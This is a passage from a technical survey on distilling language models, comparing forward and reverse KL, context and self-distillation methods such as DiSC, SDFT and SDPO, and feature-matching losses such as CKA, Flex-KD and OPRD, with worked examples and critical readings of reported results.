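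Suppose the teacher answers "yes" with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.3 in another, and the contexts are equally likely. With forward KL, the student learns to say "yes" with probability 0.60. For reverse KL, the geometric means are $\sqrt{0.9\times0.3}=0.520$ for "yes" and $\sqrt{0.1\times0.7}=0.265$ for "no", so the student learns to say "yes" with probability $0.520/(0.520+0.265)\approx0.66$. The remaining loss is 0.21 under forward KL and 0.24 under reverse KL.

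The compromises differ more when one context almost rules out a reply. Suppose half of the contexts allow medical advice and half forbid it. The teacher gives advice with probability 0.9 in the permissive contexts and 0.001 in the others. A student trained with forward KL then gives advice about 45% of the time, compared with about 9% for reverse KL. Reverse KL strongly suppresses a reply that even one common context rules out, whereas forward KL retains it if another context favours it.

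For replies of more than one token, it also matters whether the teacher or the student writes the text on which the loss compares them. Suppose the teacher's hidden context is one of two equally likely solutions to the same equation, one by factoring and one by the quadratic formula. If the teacher writes the reply and begins with "Factor", its context is probably the factoring solution, so the student learns to continue by factoring. If the student writes "Factor", it does so without having seen the context, so both solutions remain equally likely and half of the training signal comes from a teacher with the quadratic formula solution in its prompt. The conflict can be mild, because that teacher also has the student's text in its input and may continue factoring anyway.

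Most datasets pair each question with only one context, so a large enough student could memorise every pair. But the student uses the same weights for similar questions, so in practice it roughly averages over the contexts of questions it treats alike.

### Learning facts from documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal wanted to add knowledge from documents to a chat model without damaging its other skills. Ordinary context distillation needs questions about the documents, and they had only the documents. Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), uses the beginning of each document as the hidden context for a later sentence.

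For each document of $n$ sentences, the program picks the last sentence and a random selection of others, never including the opening one. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the teacher and receives everything that comes before a chosen sentence. The student receives nothing before it. If $I$ is the set of chosen sentences, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathrm{KL}\big(R(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\|\,S(s_i)\big)$$

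with the KL computed token by token along the sentence $s_i$. As both models process a sentence, they also have its own earlier tokens.

This needs only one forward pass, or run through the network, for each model. The teacher computes a next-token distribution at every position in the document, each based on all the preceding text. For the student, DiSC joins the chosen sentences into one input and blocks the connections between them, so the student processes each sentence independently. DiSC takes its training text from the document itself, whereas an earlier method used the teacher to generate a continuation of each document, which is slow.

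For example, an invented document might read: "Mara Lind left the port authority in May. Her deputy, Tomas Rehn, now runs it. Rehn plans to open the port at night." At the start of the third sentence, the student has no information about the topic, so the best it can do is average over all the documents. Once it has processed "Rehn plans to", the name largely identifies the document. The teacher predicts something about a port, and the student can learn to connect Rehn with ports. But the last sentence never serves as context, so the student learns that the port will open at night only to the extent that the teacher could have predicted it from the first two sentences.

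Padmanabhan and colleagues tested four chat models on 5,000 synthetic news articles about changes in the world and on 3,226 biomedical documents. They tried several learning rates for each method and selected the run that learned the most without losing more than about five points in instruction following, mathematics or coding. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news articles, with an extra row for fine-tuning at the learning rate that taught the model the most facts.

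| | New facts | Instructions | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no limit on forgetting | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Earlier context distillation, limited forgetting | 32.1 | 79.4 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| DiSC, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The paper's introduction reports that fine-tuning lost over 25 points in mathematics while DiSC lost under five, though the results table puts DiSC's loss at 5.5. But that comparison uses different rules for choosing the learning rate. A better learning rate recovered 21 of the 25 points for fine-tuning and reduced its score on new knowledge by less than five points. Compared with this better-tuned version, DiSC learns more for a similar amount of forgetting. At the highest learning rate tested, DiSC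 lost 8.4 points in instruction following while fine-tuning lost 14.9, and DiSC still learned more.

Among the runs with limited forgetting, DiSC learned the most in all eight combinations of model and document collection. In six of them, it also beat fine-tuning with no limit on forgetting. Its lead over the next-best method was 0.8 to 9.1 points on the news articles and 1.0 to 5.8 points on the biomedical documents, but the biomedical test has only 209 questions, so one point is about two answers. Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning preserved old skills in only some settings.

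The skills that fine-tuning damaged were mostly those that the models had gained during chat training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.4 in mathematics before chat training, 49.9 after it, and 24.5 after fine-tuning on the news articles. Across seven tests, the correlation between the gain from chat training and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The true correlations may be lower, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same chat-model score, so any chance error in it shifts both in the same direction. Still, the pattern suggests that DiSC did better partly because all its targets come from the chat model itself, whereas the news articles don't reflect the chat training.

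### Learning a skill from demonstrations

DiSC trains on text that people or other programs have written. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) trains on the student's own answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, start from a set of questions with an expert's demonstration for each. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
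2. The teacher receives the question, the demonstration and an instruction to respond in its own way. It doesn't write anything. It computes its next-token distribution at every position of the student's answer.
3. The program compares the two distributions at each position and updates the student.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the student's, which makes it an EMA teacher.

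The teacher can thus correct the student where the student's own attempts go wrong, and it provides far more detail than a reward does. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of such methods for mathematical reasoning, gives the example of a 1,024-token answer with a vocabulary of about 150,000. Distillation compares about 150 million pairs of probabilities for that answer, while reinforcement learning often has a single score.

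Shenfeld and colleagues' theory uses reverse KL and connects the method to reinforcement learning. As the previous section showed, any distribution $P^*$ that assigns probability only to replies the reference can give is the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with reward $\beta\ln(P^*/R)$ plus a constant. They substitute the teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt, for $P^*$. The implied reward for a reply is then the amount by which the demonstration raises the reply's log probability, so nobody has to write a reward function. The algebra also holds for a bad teacher, so the argument depends on the assumption that a model with a demonstration in its prompt behaves almost like the best policy near the current one.

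They checked this assumption on a tool-use task, in which the model has to choose the right command for a piece of software. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples on its own and 100% as the teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt. The teacher could have copied the correct command from the demonstration, but the researchers read 50 of its answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Putting demonstrations in the prompt therefore produced correct behaviour while changing the distribution less than fine-tuning did. The main experiments use forward KL because it worked better than reverse KL, the loss that the theory describes.

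To test new knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They also asked the model indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles alone | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
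| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

Context distillation aims for the result in the last row, and SDFT comes close to it without the article. The student got 89% of the direct questions completely right when the teacher's prompt contained both the article and a correct answer, and 75% when it contained only the article.

When the researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, the model kept the earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT also helped when the demonstrations contained no reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, scored 31.2% on medical questions before this training. Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers shortened its reasoning and lowered the score to 23.5%, while SDFT raised the score to 43.7% and kept the reasoning close to its original length.

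SDFT is limited by how well the model can use a demonstration. On science questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with a seven-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. It also needs about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and takes four times as long, because the student has to write an answer at every step.

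As a side effect of implicit conditioning, the trained student sometimes opens an answer with "Based on the text..." when its prompt contains no such text. It learned this by matching a teacher that had a text to refer to. Shenfeld and colleagues suppress this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which they describe as a heuristic.

### Who writes, how the teacher moves and which KL

DiSC and SDFT differ in several ways at once, so their results can't show which difference matters. Zuin and colleagues put such methods into a common form. For a question $x$, a hidden context $c$ and a text $y$, the loss is

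$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t d\big(R(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t}),\;S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

averaged over the training examples. The developer chooses who writes $y$, how fast the teacher's weights follow the student's, and which divergence to use for $d$. Ordinary fine-tuning is a special case in which $y$ is the demonstration and the "teacher" gives each of its tokens a probability of one.

Two other methods, which Robert and Qader describe in detail, also have this form. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) gives the teacher a reference solution. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) gives the teacher feedback, such as the error message from running the student's code. SDPO uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence from each model to a blend of the two.

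| | Who writes the text | Teacher | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Author of the demonstration | Certain of each token | Forward KL |
| DiSC | Author of the document | Frozen | Forward KL |
| SDFT | Student | EMA | Forward KL |
| OPSD | Student | Frozen | Forward KL |
| SDPO | Student | EMA, or a blend with the initial teacher | Jensen-Shannon |

Zuin and colleagues trained all 20 combinations of two writers (student or teacher), five rates for the teacher (0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25) and the two directions of KL. They repeated each combination across five tasks, two models, three learning rates and two random seeds, for a total of 1,200 runs.

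Two of the tasks conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. One is the base-nine arithmetic described earlier. The other is about positions on a grid where directions are rotated by 90 degrees, but the questions don't mention this. For a point one cell "down" from $(-2,3)$, the expected answer is $(-3,3)$ instead of $(-2,2)$. A control task uses the same questions with ordinary directions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got 26% of the control questions right and 1.5% of the rotated ones. The remaining tasks are tool use and chemistry, both from Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

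**Who writes the training text.** For both models, text written by the teacher raised acquisition by a median of 8 points over text written by the student on the tasks that contradict old habits. It made little or no difference on the other tasks, though the student's text did better on one of them. Median retention differed by less than a point. The teacher's text probably helps acquisition because a student with a firm habit of base-ten arithmetic keeps writing base-ten steps, so it rarely reaches the positions where base nine would be the natural continuation. The teacher has a base-nine solution in its prompt, so it writes text that reaches them.

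This limits how far one can generalise from Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the student's own text worked better than teacher-written text on tool use. Tool use doesn't contradict the model's habits, and their teacher-written text was a fixed dataset, whereas in the 1,200 runs the teacher wrote new text throughout training.

The rate at which the teacher moves had the largest effect on acquisition in every task. As the rate increased, acquisition first rose and then fell. For tool use and chemistry on Qwen, acquisition with a frozen teacher was already close to the best. Base-nine arithmetic and both compass tasks gained most of their acquisition from a moving teacher. On Qwen, moving teachers gave higher acquisition than the frozen one at every rate up to 0.10, with a median drop in retention of less than half a point. On Ministral 3 3B, the gain in acquisition peaked at a rate of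 0.05 and had become a loss by 0.25.

**KL direction.** On base-nine arithmetic with Qwen and a frozen teacher, switching from reverse to forward KL raised acquisition by 5.8 points and lowered retention by 1.9. Adjusting the teacher's rate instead gave the 42-point gain reported earlier, with a smaller loss of retention. On Ministral, with the best rate for each direction, forward KL scored 11.5 points higher on acquisition than reverse KL, with the same retention. Gemma-4-12B, from a third model family, behaved like Qwen on this task. Developers therefore can't assume that the best direction for one model is the best for another.

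Ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations still reached the highest acquisition in eight of the ten combinations of model and task, though it lost 3 to 21 points of retention. The two exceptions were tool use and chemistry on Qwen2.5-7B, and Shenfeld and colleagues had used both tasks with that model. Their claim that SDFT "consistently outperforms SFT" therefore fails for acquisition in most combinations. It holds better for the trade-off between acquisition and retention, since 17 of 20 groups of self-distillation runs on Qwen and 14 of 20 on Ministral retained more than fine-tuning did at the same level of acquisition.

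### Why a frozen teacher both anchors and limits

Zuin and colleagues' toy model helps to explain the effect of the teacher's rate. Let $p_0$ be the model's initial distribution on the new task and $r$ the distribution it should learn. In the toy model, the hidden context moves the initial teacher a fraction $\kappa$ of the way from one to the other:

$$q_0=(1-\kappa)\,p_0+\kappa\,r$$

If the teacher is frozen, the student's target never gets better than $q_0$. If $\kappa=0.3$, a student that matches the teacher perfectly has closed 30% of the gap, and further training can't close the rest.

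Suppose we now copy the student's weights into the teacher, and the context again moves the teacher 30% of the remaining way. After the student catches up a second time, 49% of the original gap remains, and further rounds leave 34% and then 24%. With $\kappa=0.9$, only 10% remains after the first round, so a moving teacher can add little. This calculation is simplified, because the help from the context changes as the weights change. But in the toy model's simulations, too, the gain from a moving teacher shrinks and the best rate becomes slower as $\kappa$ grows. The researchers didn't measure $\kappa$ in the language models. The closest evidence is that a frozen teacher achieved between a few percent and almost all of fine-tuning's gain in those models.

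A frozen teacher's fixed target limits what the student can learn, but it also keeps the student close to the original model. Suppose an update changes the student's predictions at tokens where the hidden context is irrelevant. A frozen teacher still gives the original probabilities there, so the next update on similar text pulls the student back. An EMA teacher gradually takes on the same error and stops correcting it. After $k$ steps, it has absorbed a fraction $1-(1-\alpha)^k$ of a lasting change in the student's weights. It absorbs half of the change in about 34 steps at $\alpha=0.02$ and in fewer than three at $\alpha=0.25$. At $\alpha=0.25$, the fastest rate, training Qwen on teacher-written text with forward KL left accuracy on every task at or below its untrained level.

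At the extreme, the teacher is the current student with the context in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this made training unstable, because small random changes in the student fed back into its targets. With a frozen teacher, training was stable but the student learned less. A teacher whose weights were an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's worked best.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

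Most of the evidence so far compares self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning, which is known to cause forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a harder comparison by training models with SDPO and with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, which scores each answer as a whole. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on mathematics alone. AIME contains competition mathematics problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles.

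| | AIME | GPQA | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 |
| GRPO | 44.7 | 62.8 | 80.8 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
| SDPO, EMA teacher with $\alpha=0.05$ | 34.4 | 55.9 | 73.7 |

With a frozen teacher, the model trained with SDPO gained much more in mathematics than the one trained with GRPO, but lost more elsewhere. Its scores fell most on tests moderately similar to the training data, and mostly rose on tests that were very similar or very different. Wang and colleagues suggest that partly related tasks are close enough to be disrupted by training but too different to benefit from it.

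The differences grew when they trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. By the end, GRPO scored higher than the original model in every category. SDPO with a frozen teacher had fallen back to 34% in mathematics, about where it began, and scored 10% in tool use, against 49% for the original model. With an EMA teacher at 0.05, SDPO collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. Both methods train on the student's own text, so these results contradict any general claim that doing so prevents forgetting.

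Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of how far the teacher moves from the effect of how often it moves. They froze the teacher for ten steps at a time, then moved it 40% of the way to the student, which is about as far as an EMA at 0.05 moves in ten steps. After mathematics training, this averaged 71.8% over five tests, against 65.3% for the continuous EMA. Copying the student completely every ten steps gave 72.9%, and never moving the teacher gave 71.9%. Robert and Qader warn that two random seeds can differ by up to 15 points on a 30-question AIME exam. The one-point lead of complete copying over the teacher that never moved may therefore be noise, while the larger gap to the continuous EMA is more convincing.

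The paper's title refers to the number of tokens that receive a teacher's correction. Including the chain of reasoning in the loss, as well as the final answer, helped in tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a set form, but hurt in mathematics and science. The researchers think it hurt there because long reasoning contains hesitations, mistakes and formatting habits that have little to do with whether the answer is right, and the loss trains the student to copy them all.

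Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the forgetting. In the three-reply example, the student with probabilities of 0.10, 0.675 and 0.225 is right 90% of the time. Its reverse KL from the reference is 0.55, the lowest of any student that is right this often. If the solution in the teacher's prompt resembles reply 3, the student might instead learn 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. This second student is right equally often, but its reverse KL from the reference is 1.37. They prove that the excess, 0.82, equals the KL of the second student from the first.

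The proof shows how a teacher with one particular solution can cause changes that the task does not require. However, the same inequality applies to any student that is right equally often, including one trained with GRPO. To conclude that GRPO forgets less, one must also assume that it comes nearer to the closest distribution, and in these experiments GRPO had no KL penalty to keep it there.

The training settings weaken the comparison further. SDPO used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's and four times as many questions per step, which would be expected to change the weights more, whatever the loss. One of the paper's experiments supports this concern. The researchers took the model trained on mathematics with a frozen teacher, kept only the largest components of the change to each weight matrix, and halved them. The resulting model scored 50.2% on AIME, still above GRPO, and recovered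 to 61.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on ZebraLogic, each within 1.5 points of GRPO. At least after training on a single subject, much of SDPO's extra forgetting seems to come from how far the weights moved, and a developer can reduce that movement while still using the teacher.

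## Losses that match hidden representations

The losses so far compare the probabilities that two models give to the next token. Feature matching instead compares the vectors inside their layers. Both models run on the same text, and training adjusts the student to reduce the difference between its vectors and the teacher's at chosen layers and positions. Defining that difference is hard because two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates.

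### Which changes each loss ignores

Suppose a layer of the teacher gives three inputs the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. A readout with weights $(1,0)$ stands in for the rest of the network. It returns the first coordinate, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 1.

The table compares three students that have the same readout but different vectors. The rotated student has the teacher's vectors turned by 90 degrees, to $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. The doubled student has the teacher's vectors at twice their length. The shrunk student has the teacher's vectors with the second coordinate reduced to 1% of its value. The losses are summed over the three inputs, except in the last two rows, where each loss compares all three inputs at once.

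| | Rotated | Doubled | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (teacher: 1, 0, 1) | 0, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Squared distance | 8 | 4 | 1.96 |
| Squared distance, best linear projector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared distance, best orthogonal projector | 0 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Cosine loss | 3 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Squared difference of similarity matrices | 0 | 90 | 4.00 |
| 1 − CKA | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Only the shrunk student gives the right outputs, and no loss in the table singles it out.

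**Squared distance.** Write $h_R^\ell(x)$ and $h_S^\ell(x)$ for the teacher's and the student's vectors at layer $\ell$. With a set of layers $A$ and $N$ inputs or token positions, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{\ell\in A}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|h_S^\ell(x_i)-h_R^\ell(x_i)\big\|^2$$

It requires layers of equal width and ignores nothing. It is zero only if the student's vectors equal the teacher's on every comparison input.

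The squared distance also penalises harmless changes. If the rotated student had the readout $(0,1)$, its outputs would be 1, 0 and 1, the same as the teacher's, but the squared distance would still be 8. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, makes this argument for whole networks. If $Q$ is a rotation and $W$ the weights that read the vector $h$, then $(hQ)(Q^\top W)=hW$, so rotating the vectors and counter-rotating the weights leaves the function unchanged. When Han applied a random rotation to the vectors at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the squared distance per input rose to about 700,000.

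Han treats the rule as only approximate for most rotations of a transformer, because normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. But moving those factors into the next layer's weights makes the rule exact for the usual kind of normalisation, at least in models whose input and output layers don't share weights.

A projector is a small trained map that converts the student's vectors into the teacher's coordinates, so the two models can have different widths. Romero and colleagues used one in 2014 for FitNets, thin and deep networks that learned from "hints" in a teacher's middle layer. With a matrix $W$ as the projector, the loss for one input is $\|h_S W-h_R\|^2$. For a student of width 896 and a teacher of width 1,536, the projector adds about 1.4 million weights for each pair of layers. The developer discards these weights after training.

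A flexible projector can reduce the loss to zero without changing the student. For the shrunk student, it multiplies the second coordinate by 100. The student then gets no gradient, although its second coordinate is still a hundredth of the teacher's. A readout of that coordinate would return 0, 0.01 and 0.01 instead of 0, 1 and 1. In general, a linear projector can undo any invertible linear change to the student's vectors. If the student's vectors for a set of inputs are linearly independent, it can even map them to the vectors of an unrelated teacher. Training on far more positions than the layer has dimensions normally prevents this with a linear projector, but a deep network used as the projector can still do it. Han therefore recommends low-capacity projectors.

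An orthogonal projector can rotate and reflect vectors but can't stretch them, so it preserves the lengths of the student's vectors and the angles between them. The student can reach zero loss only if these lengths and angles match the teacher's. In the table, the rotated student has zero loss, while the shrunk student has a loss of at least 1.50 and still receives a gradient. When the layers have equal width, the best orthogonal projector is $UV^\top$, where $H_S^\top H_R=U\Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition and the rows of $H_S$ and $H_R$ are the student's and teacher's vectors.

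**Cosine similarity.** The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$1-\frac{h_S\cdot h_R}{\|h_S\|\,\|h_R\|}$$

This loss ignores the length of every vector, even if the lengths change by different factors for different inputs. It takes about as much compute as squared distance and also needs the student's and teacher's vectors to have the same width. The doubled student has zero loss although its outputs are twice as large as the teacher's. The rotated student has a loss of 1 for each input because each of its vectors is at right angles to the teacher's.

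**Similarity matrices and CKA.** Another approach is to compare the inputs with one another inside each model. The matrix $K=HH^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs. For the teacher and the rotated student alike, it is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Since $K$ has one row and one column per input, the models can have different widths. A loss on the squared difference between the two matrices stays the same when either model's vectors are rotated or reflected, but it depends on their scale, because doubling a model's vectors multiplies every entry of its matrix by four.

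Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019 for measuring how similar two representations are, removes the scale as well. It first subtracts each coordinate's average over the inputs, which gives centred matrices $\hat K$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}(\hat K_S)_{ij}(\hat K_R)_{ij}}{\|\hat K_S\|\,\|\hat K_R\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is one minus CKA. It ignores rotations, reflections, a common rescaling and a shift of all vectors by the same amount. Unlike the linear projector, it still registers the shrunk second coordinate. Its cost grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a thousand positions give a matrix of a million entries, and each batch contains only the similarities among its own inputs.

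**Other relations between examples.** Related losses compare the distances or angles between examples. Rotating all the student's vectors doesn't change these losses either, and shifting all the vectors by the same amount doesn't change the losses based on distances. *SimOPD* (2026) applies the idea to text that the student writes. It stores the student's and teacher's representations of earlier responses. For a new response, each model's similarities to its stored representations become a probability distribution, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If similarity is measured by dot product or angle, rotating all the student's vectors also leaves this loss unchanged.

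### Directions that affect the output

Five of the six losses in the table penalise the shrunk student for a change that the readout never uses. Saadi and Wang (2025), in *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, argue that a coordinate matters only as far as it affects the teacher's output. For a small change $\delta$ to the teacher's vector, the output $f$ changes by about

$$f(h_R+\delta)-f(h_R)\approx\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\,\delta_i$$

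They define the importance $G_i$ of coordinate $i$ as the average size of $\partial f/\partial h_i$ over the training data. For a language model, $f$ is the sum of the log probabilities in the output. In the three-input example $G=(1,0)$, so the second coordinate has no importance.

To test the measure, Saadi and Wang removed coordinates from teachers on three language-understanding tasks. Removing the most important ones quickly ruined performance. Removing the least important half had little or no effect, and random removal fell in between.

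Their method, Flex-KD, computes $G$ once and keeps as many of the teacher's most important coordinates as the student's layer has dimensions. It pairs each one with a coordinate of the student and pushes the correlation $C_m$ of every pair toward one:

$$L=\sum_m(1-C_m)^2$$

This loss requires no trained projector, and the extra computation is mainly one round of gradient calculations. Shifting any single coordinate or rescaling it by a positive factor doesn't change the correlation, so both the doubled and the shrunk student would have zero loss. In most of the experiments, the developer adds this loss to ordinary distillation on outputs.

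The table compares it with other additions to output distillation. The columns show a small BERT model's accuracy on film reviews, GPT-2's average score on five language-understanding tasks, and overlap with reference texts (ROUGE-L) for a small BART model writing summaries and a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model following instructions.

| | Film reviews | Understanding | Summaries | Instructions |
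|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distillation | 89.6 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 23.9 |
| With a projector | 89.4 | 81.5 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| With CKA | 90.1 | 81.6 | 29.2 | 24.2 |
| With Flex-KD | 90.6 | 82.0 | 30.5 | 25.8 |

Flex-KD has the best score in each column, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Its largest lead is on summaries, where Saadi and Wang took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of running those methods themselves. Projectors did worse than CKA on summaries but better on instructions.

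The evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of why it works. When Saadi and Wang also selected coordinates on film reviews by the size of their activations, ignoring the output, average accuracy was similar. Correlation also worked better as the matching loss than squared distance or cosine, so some of the gain may come from using correlation rather than the choice of coordinates.

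The ranking also depends on the coordinates, which Saadi and Wang consider arbitrary. If we rotate the example's vectors and readout by 45 degrees, the readout's two weights have the same size, 0.71, and both coordinates become equally important, although the function hasn't changed. Ranking directions instead, for example by the principal components of the gradients, would avoid this. $G$ also comes from the data for one task, so a developer who wants to protect older abilities would have to measure importance on inputs that use them.

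### Can feature matching transfer an ability?

Han goes further than Saadi and Wang, claiming that distillation transfers abilities "through the output function, not the features". In the main experiment, Han randomized the weights of all 24 layers between the input and output layers of a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained this student to match the original model, the teacher. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a ratio of 1 between the student's perplexity and the teacher's means the student predicts as well as the teacher.

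| Loss | CKA with teacher | Perplexity, student / teacher | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 | about 0% |
| KL on outputs | 0.894 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 92% |

The student trained with CKA has almost the same geometry as the teacher but can't predict text at all, while the student trained on outputs predicts nearly as well as the teacher even though its geometry is less similar. Han then used an undamaged Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B as the teacher, with a learned linear projector. The student's perplexity was 21.15 before training. Feature matching alone raised it to over a million, output matching alone lowered it to 20.77, and using both lowered it to 20.94.

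The three-input example shows why both losses fail. CKA scores the rotated student as identical to the teacher, and a projector can undo any invertible linear distortion of the teacher's vectors. Neither loss trains the output layer to adapt to these changes, so a model can reach a low loss with vectors that its output layer turns into nonsense.

The results of both experiments also depend on the inputs on which the models are compared. When training used only the CKA loss and 40% of the middle layers were damaged, CKA was 0.998 on the kind of text used in training and 0.53 on another kind. Output matching has the same limit. Han damaged a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and repaired it by output matching. The repaired model predicted familiar text as well as the teacher, but its perplexity on the second kind of text was 159 times the teacher's. Adding text of the second kind to the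 training data reduced the ratio to 1.10.

Han's results don't show that direct matching fails. For plain squared distance on the damaged models, Han reports the resulting CKA, and makes claims about lost abilities only for CKA and projector losses. Direct matching should work in some cases, because two models with the same output layer and the same vectors just before it must give the same probabilities.

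Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, tested such a case. Their student was R1-distill-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers of width 1,536. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, came from the same model through further reinforcement learning. In On-Policy Representation Distillation (OPRD), the student writes an answer, both models process it, and the loss is the squared distance between their vectors, divided by the width. Yang and colleagues matched all 28 layers at the last 2,000 tokens of each answer and used no loss on outputs. (*SimOPD* describes OPRD as first scaling every vector to length one, which would turn the loss into twice the cosine loss. Yang and colleagues' formula for models of the same architecture has no such scaling.)

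They chose the end of the answer because the models differed most there. Before training, the models' last-layer vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 97% over the first 1,600 tokens and 92% over the last 50. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem. The alternatives use reverse KL, estimated from either the token the student wrote or its 16 most likely tokens.

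| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 32.9 | 21.9 | 62.2 |
| Reverse KL, one token | 42.3 | 33.5 | 77.0 |
| Reverse KL, 16 tokens | 47.1 | 34.0 | 76.5 |
| OPRD | 49.8 | 34.6 | 79.1 |
| Teacher | 50.8 | 35.6 | 79.5 |

OPRD gained 13 to 17 points on the three sets without using any output loss in training, which contradicts a general claim that features can't transfer ability. It beat the best output loss by only 0.6 to 2.7 points, and Robert and Qader's warning about random seeds on AIME applies here too.

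The savings in time and memory are clearer. Output losses need scores for about 151,000 tokens at every position, whereas all 28 hidden vectors contain 43,008 numbers in total. OPRD took 563 minutes for 500 steps, compared with about 812 minutes for either output loss. The extra memory for an update peaked at 20.5 GB per processor with OPRD, 30.2 GB with the one-token loss, and 45.0 GB with the 16-token loss.

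Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the higher accuracy. One is that a KL estimated from one sampled token stays noisy even when the models nearly agree, while the squared distance for a given answer has no sampling noise. This is plausible, but a KL computed over the whole vocabulary also avoids this noise, and their comparison doesn't include that version.

The other reason is that the output layer discards information, so output losses leave part of the teacher's representation unmatched. The paper suggests that the student's remaining deficit lies in directions that don't affect the output. But a difference that changes no probabilities can't make an answer wrong. The paper's theorem also assumes that the output layer's weight matrix has no zero singular values. If so, at most one of the 1,536 directions has no effect on the probabilities, and the rest affect them strongly or weakly.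 Matching the internal layers may still help the student learn the teacher's method faster, or in a form that works better on new problems.

This seems to conflict with Saadi and Wang, who leave out the coordinates with weak effects. The reason may be that Saadi and Wang's students are mostly narrower than the teacher and have to leave something out, whereas Yang and colleagues' student has the same width as its teacher and starts with nearly the same vectors.

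### A different teacher and an earlier copy

Direct matching doesn't make sense when the teacher is a separately trained model. Yang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about zero between the vectors of models with different architectures, even when the widths were the same. Some image generators learn from separate vision models, and direct matching has the same problem there.

They paired the layers of a Qwen3-4B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student by relative depth and built projectors before training the student. The teacher's projector keeps the eight directions along which the teacher's vectors vary most. With both models frozen, they trained the student's projector to match the teacher's, and the projected vectors reached a cosine similarity of 95%. With 2,048 directions instead of eight, the similarity was only 77%.

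They then froze the projectors and trained the student, so that only changes to the student could reduce the remaining difference. They report that training the projector and student together worked worse. However, the loss ignores any change to the student in the 2,040 directions outside the projector's range. The eight directions are those with the most variation in the teacher, but they may not be the ones that most affect its output.

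Average accuracy on the three sets of problems rose from 2.8% to 11.2%, compared with 15.3% for one-token reverse KL and 35.9% for the teacher. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the output layer, which gets no gradient from the loss. Further training with reverse KL raised accuracy to 13.6%. Projectors were more useful when the teacher was Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which splits text into different tokens than the student does. Ordinary output matching collapsed with this teacher, while feature matching through four directions raised accuracy from 2.8% to 5.0%, far below the teacher's 50.0%.

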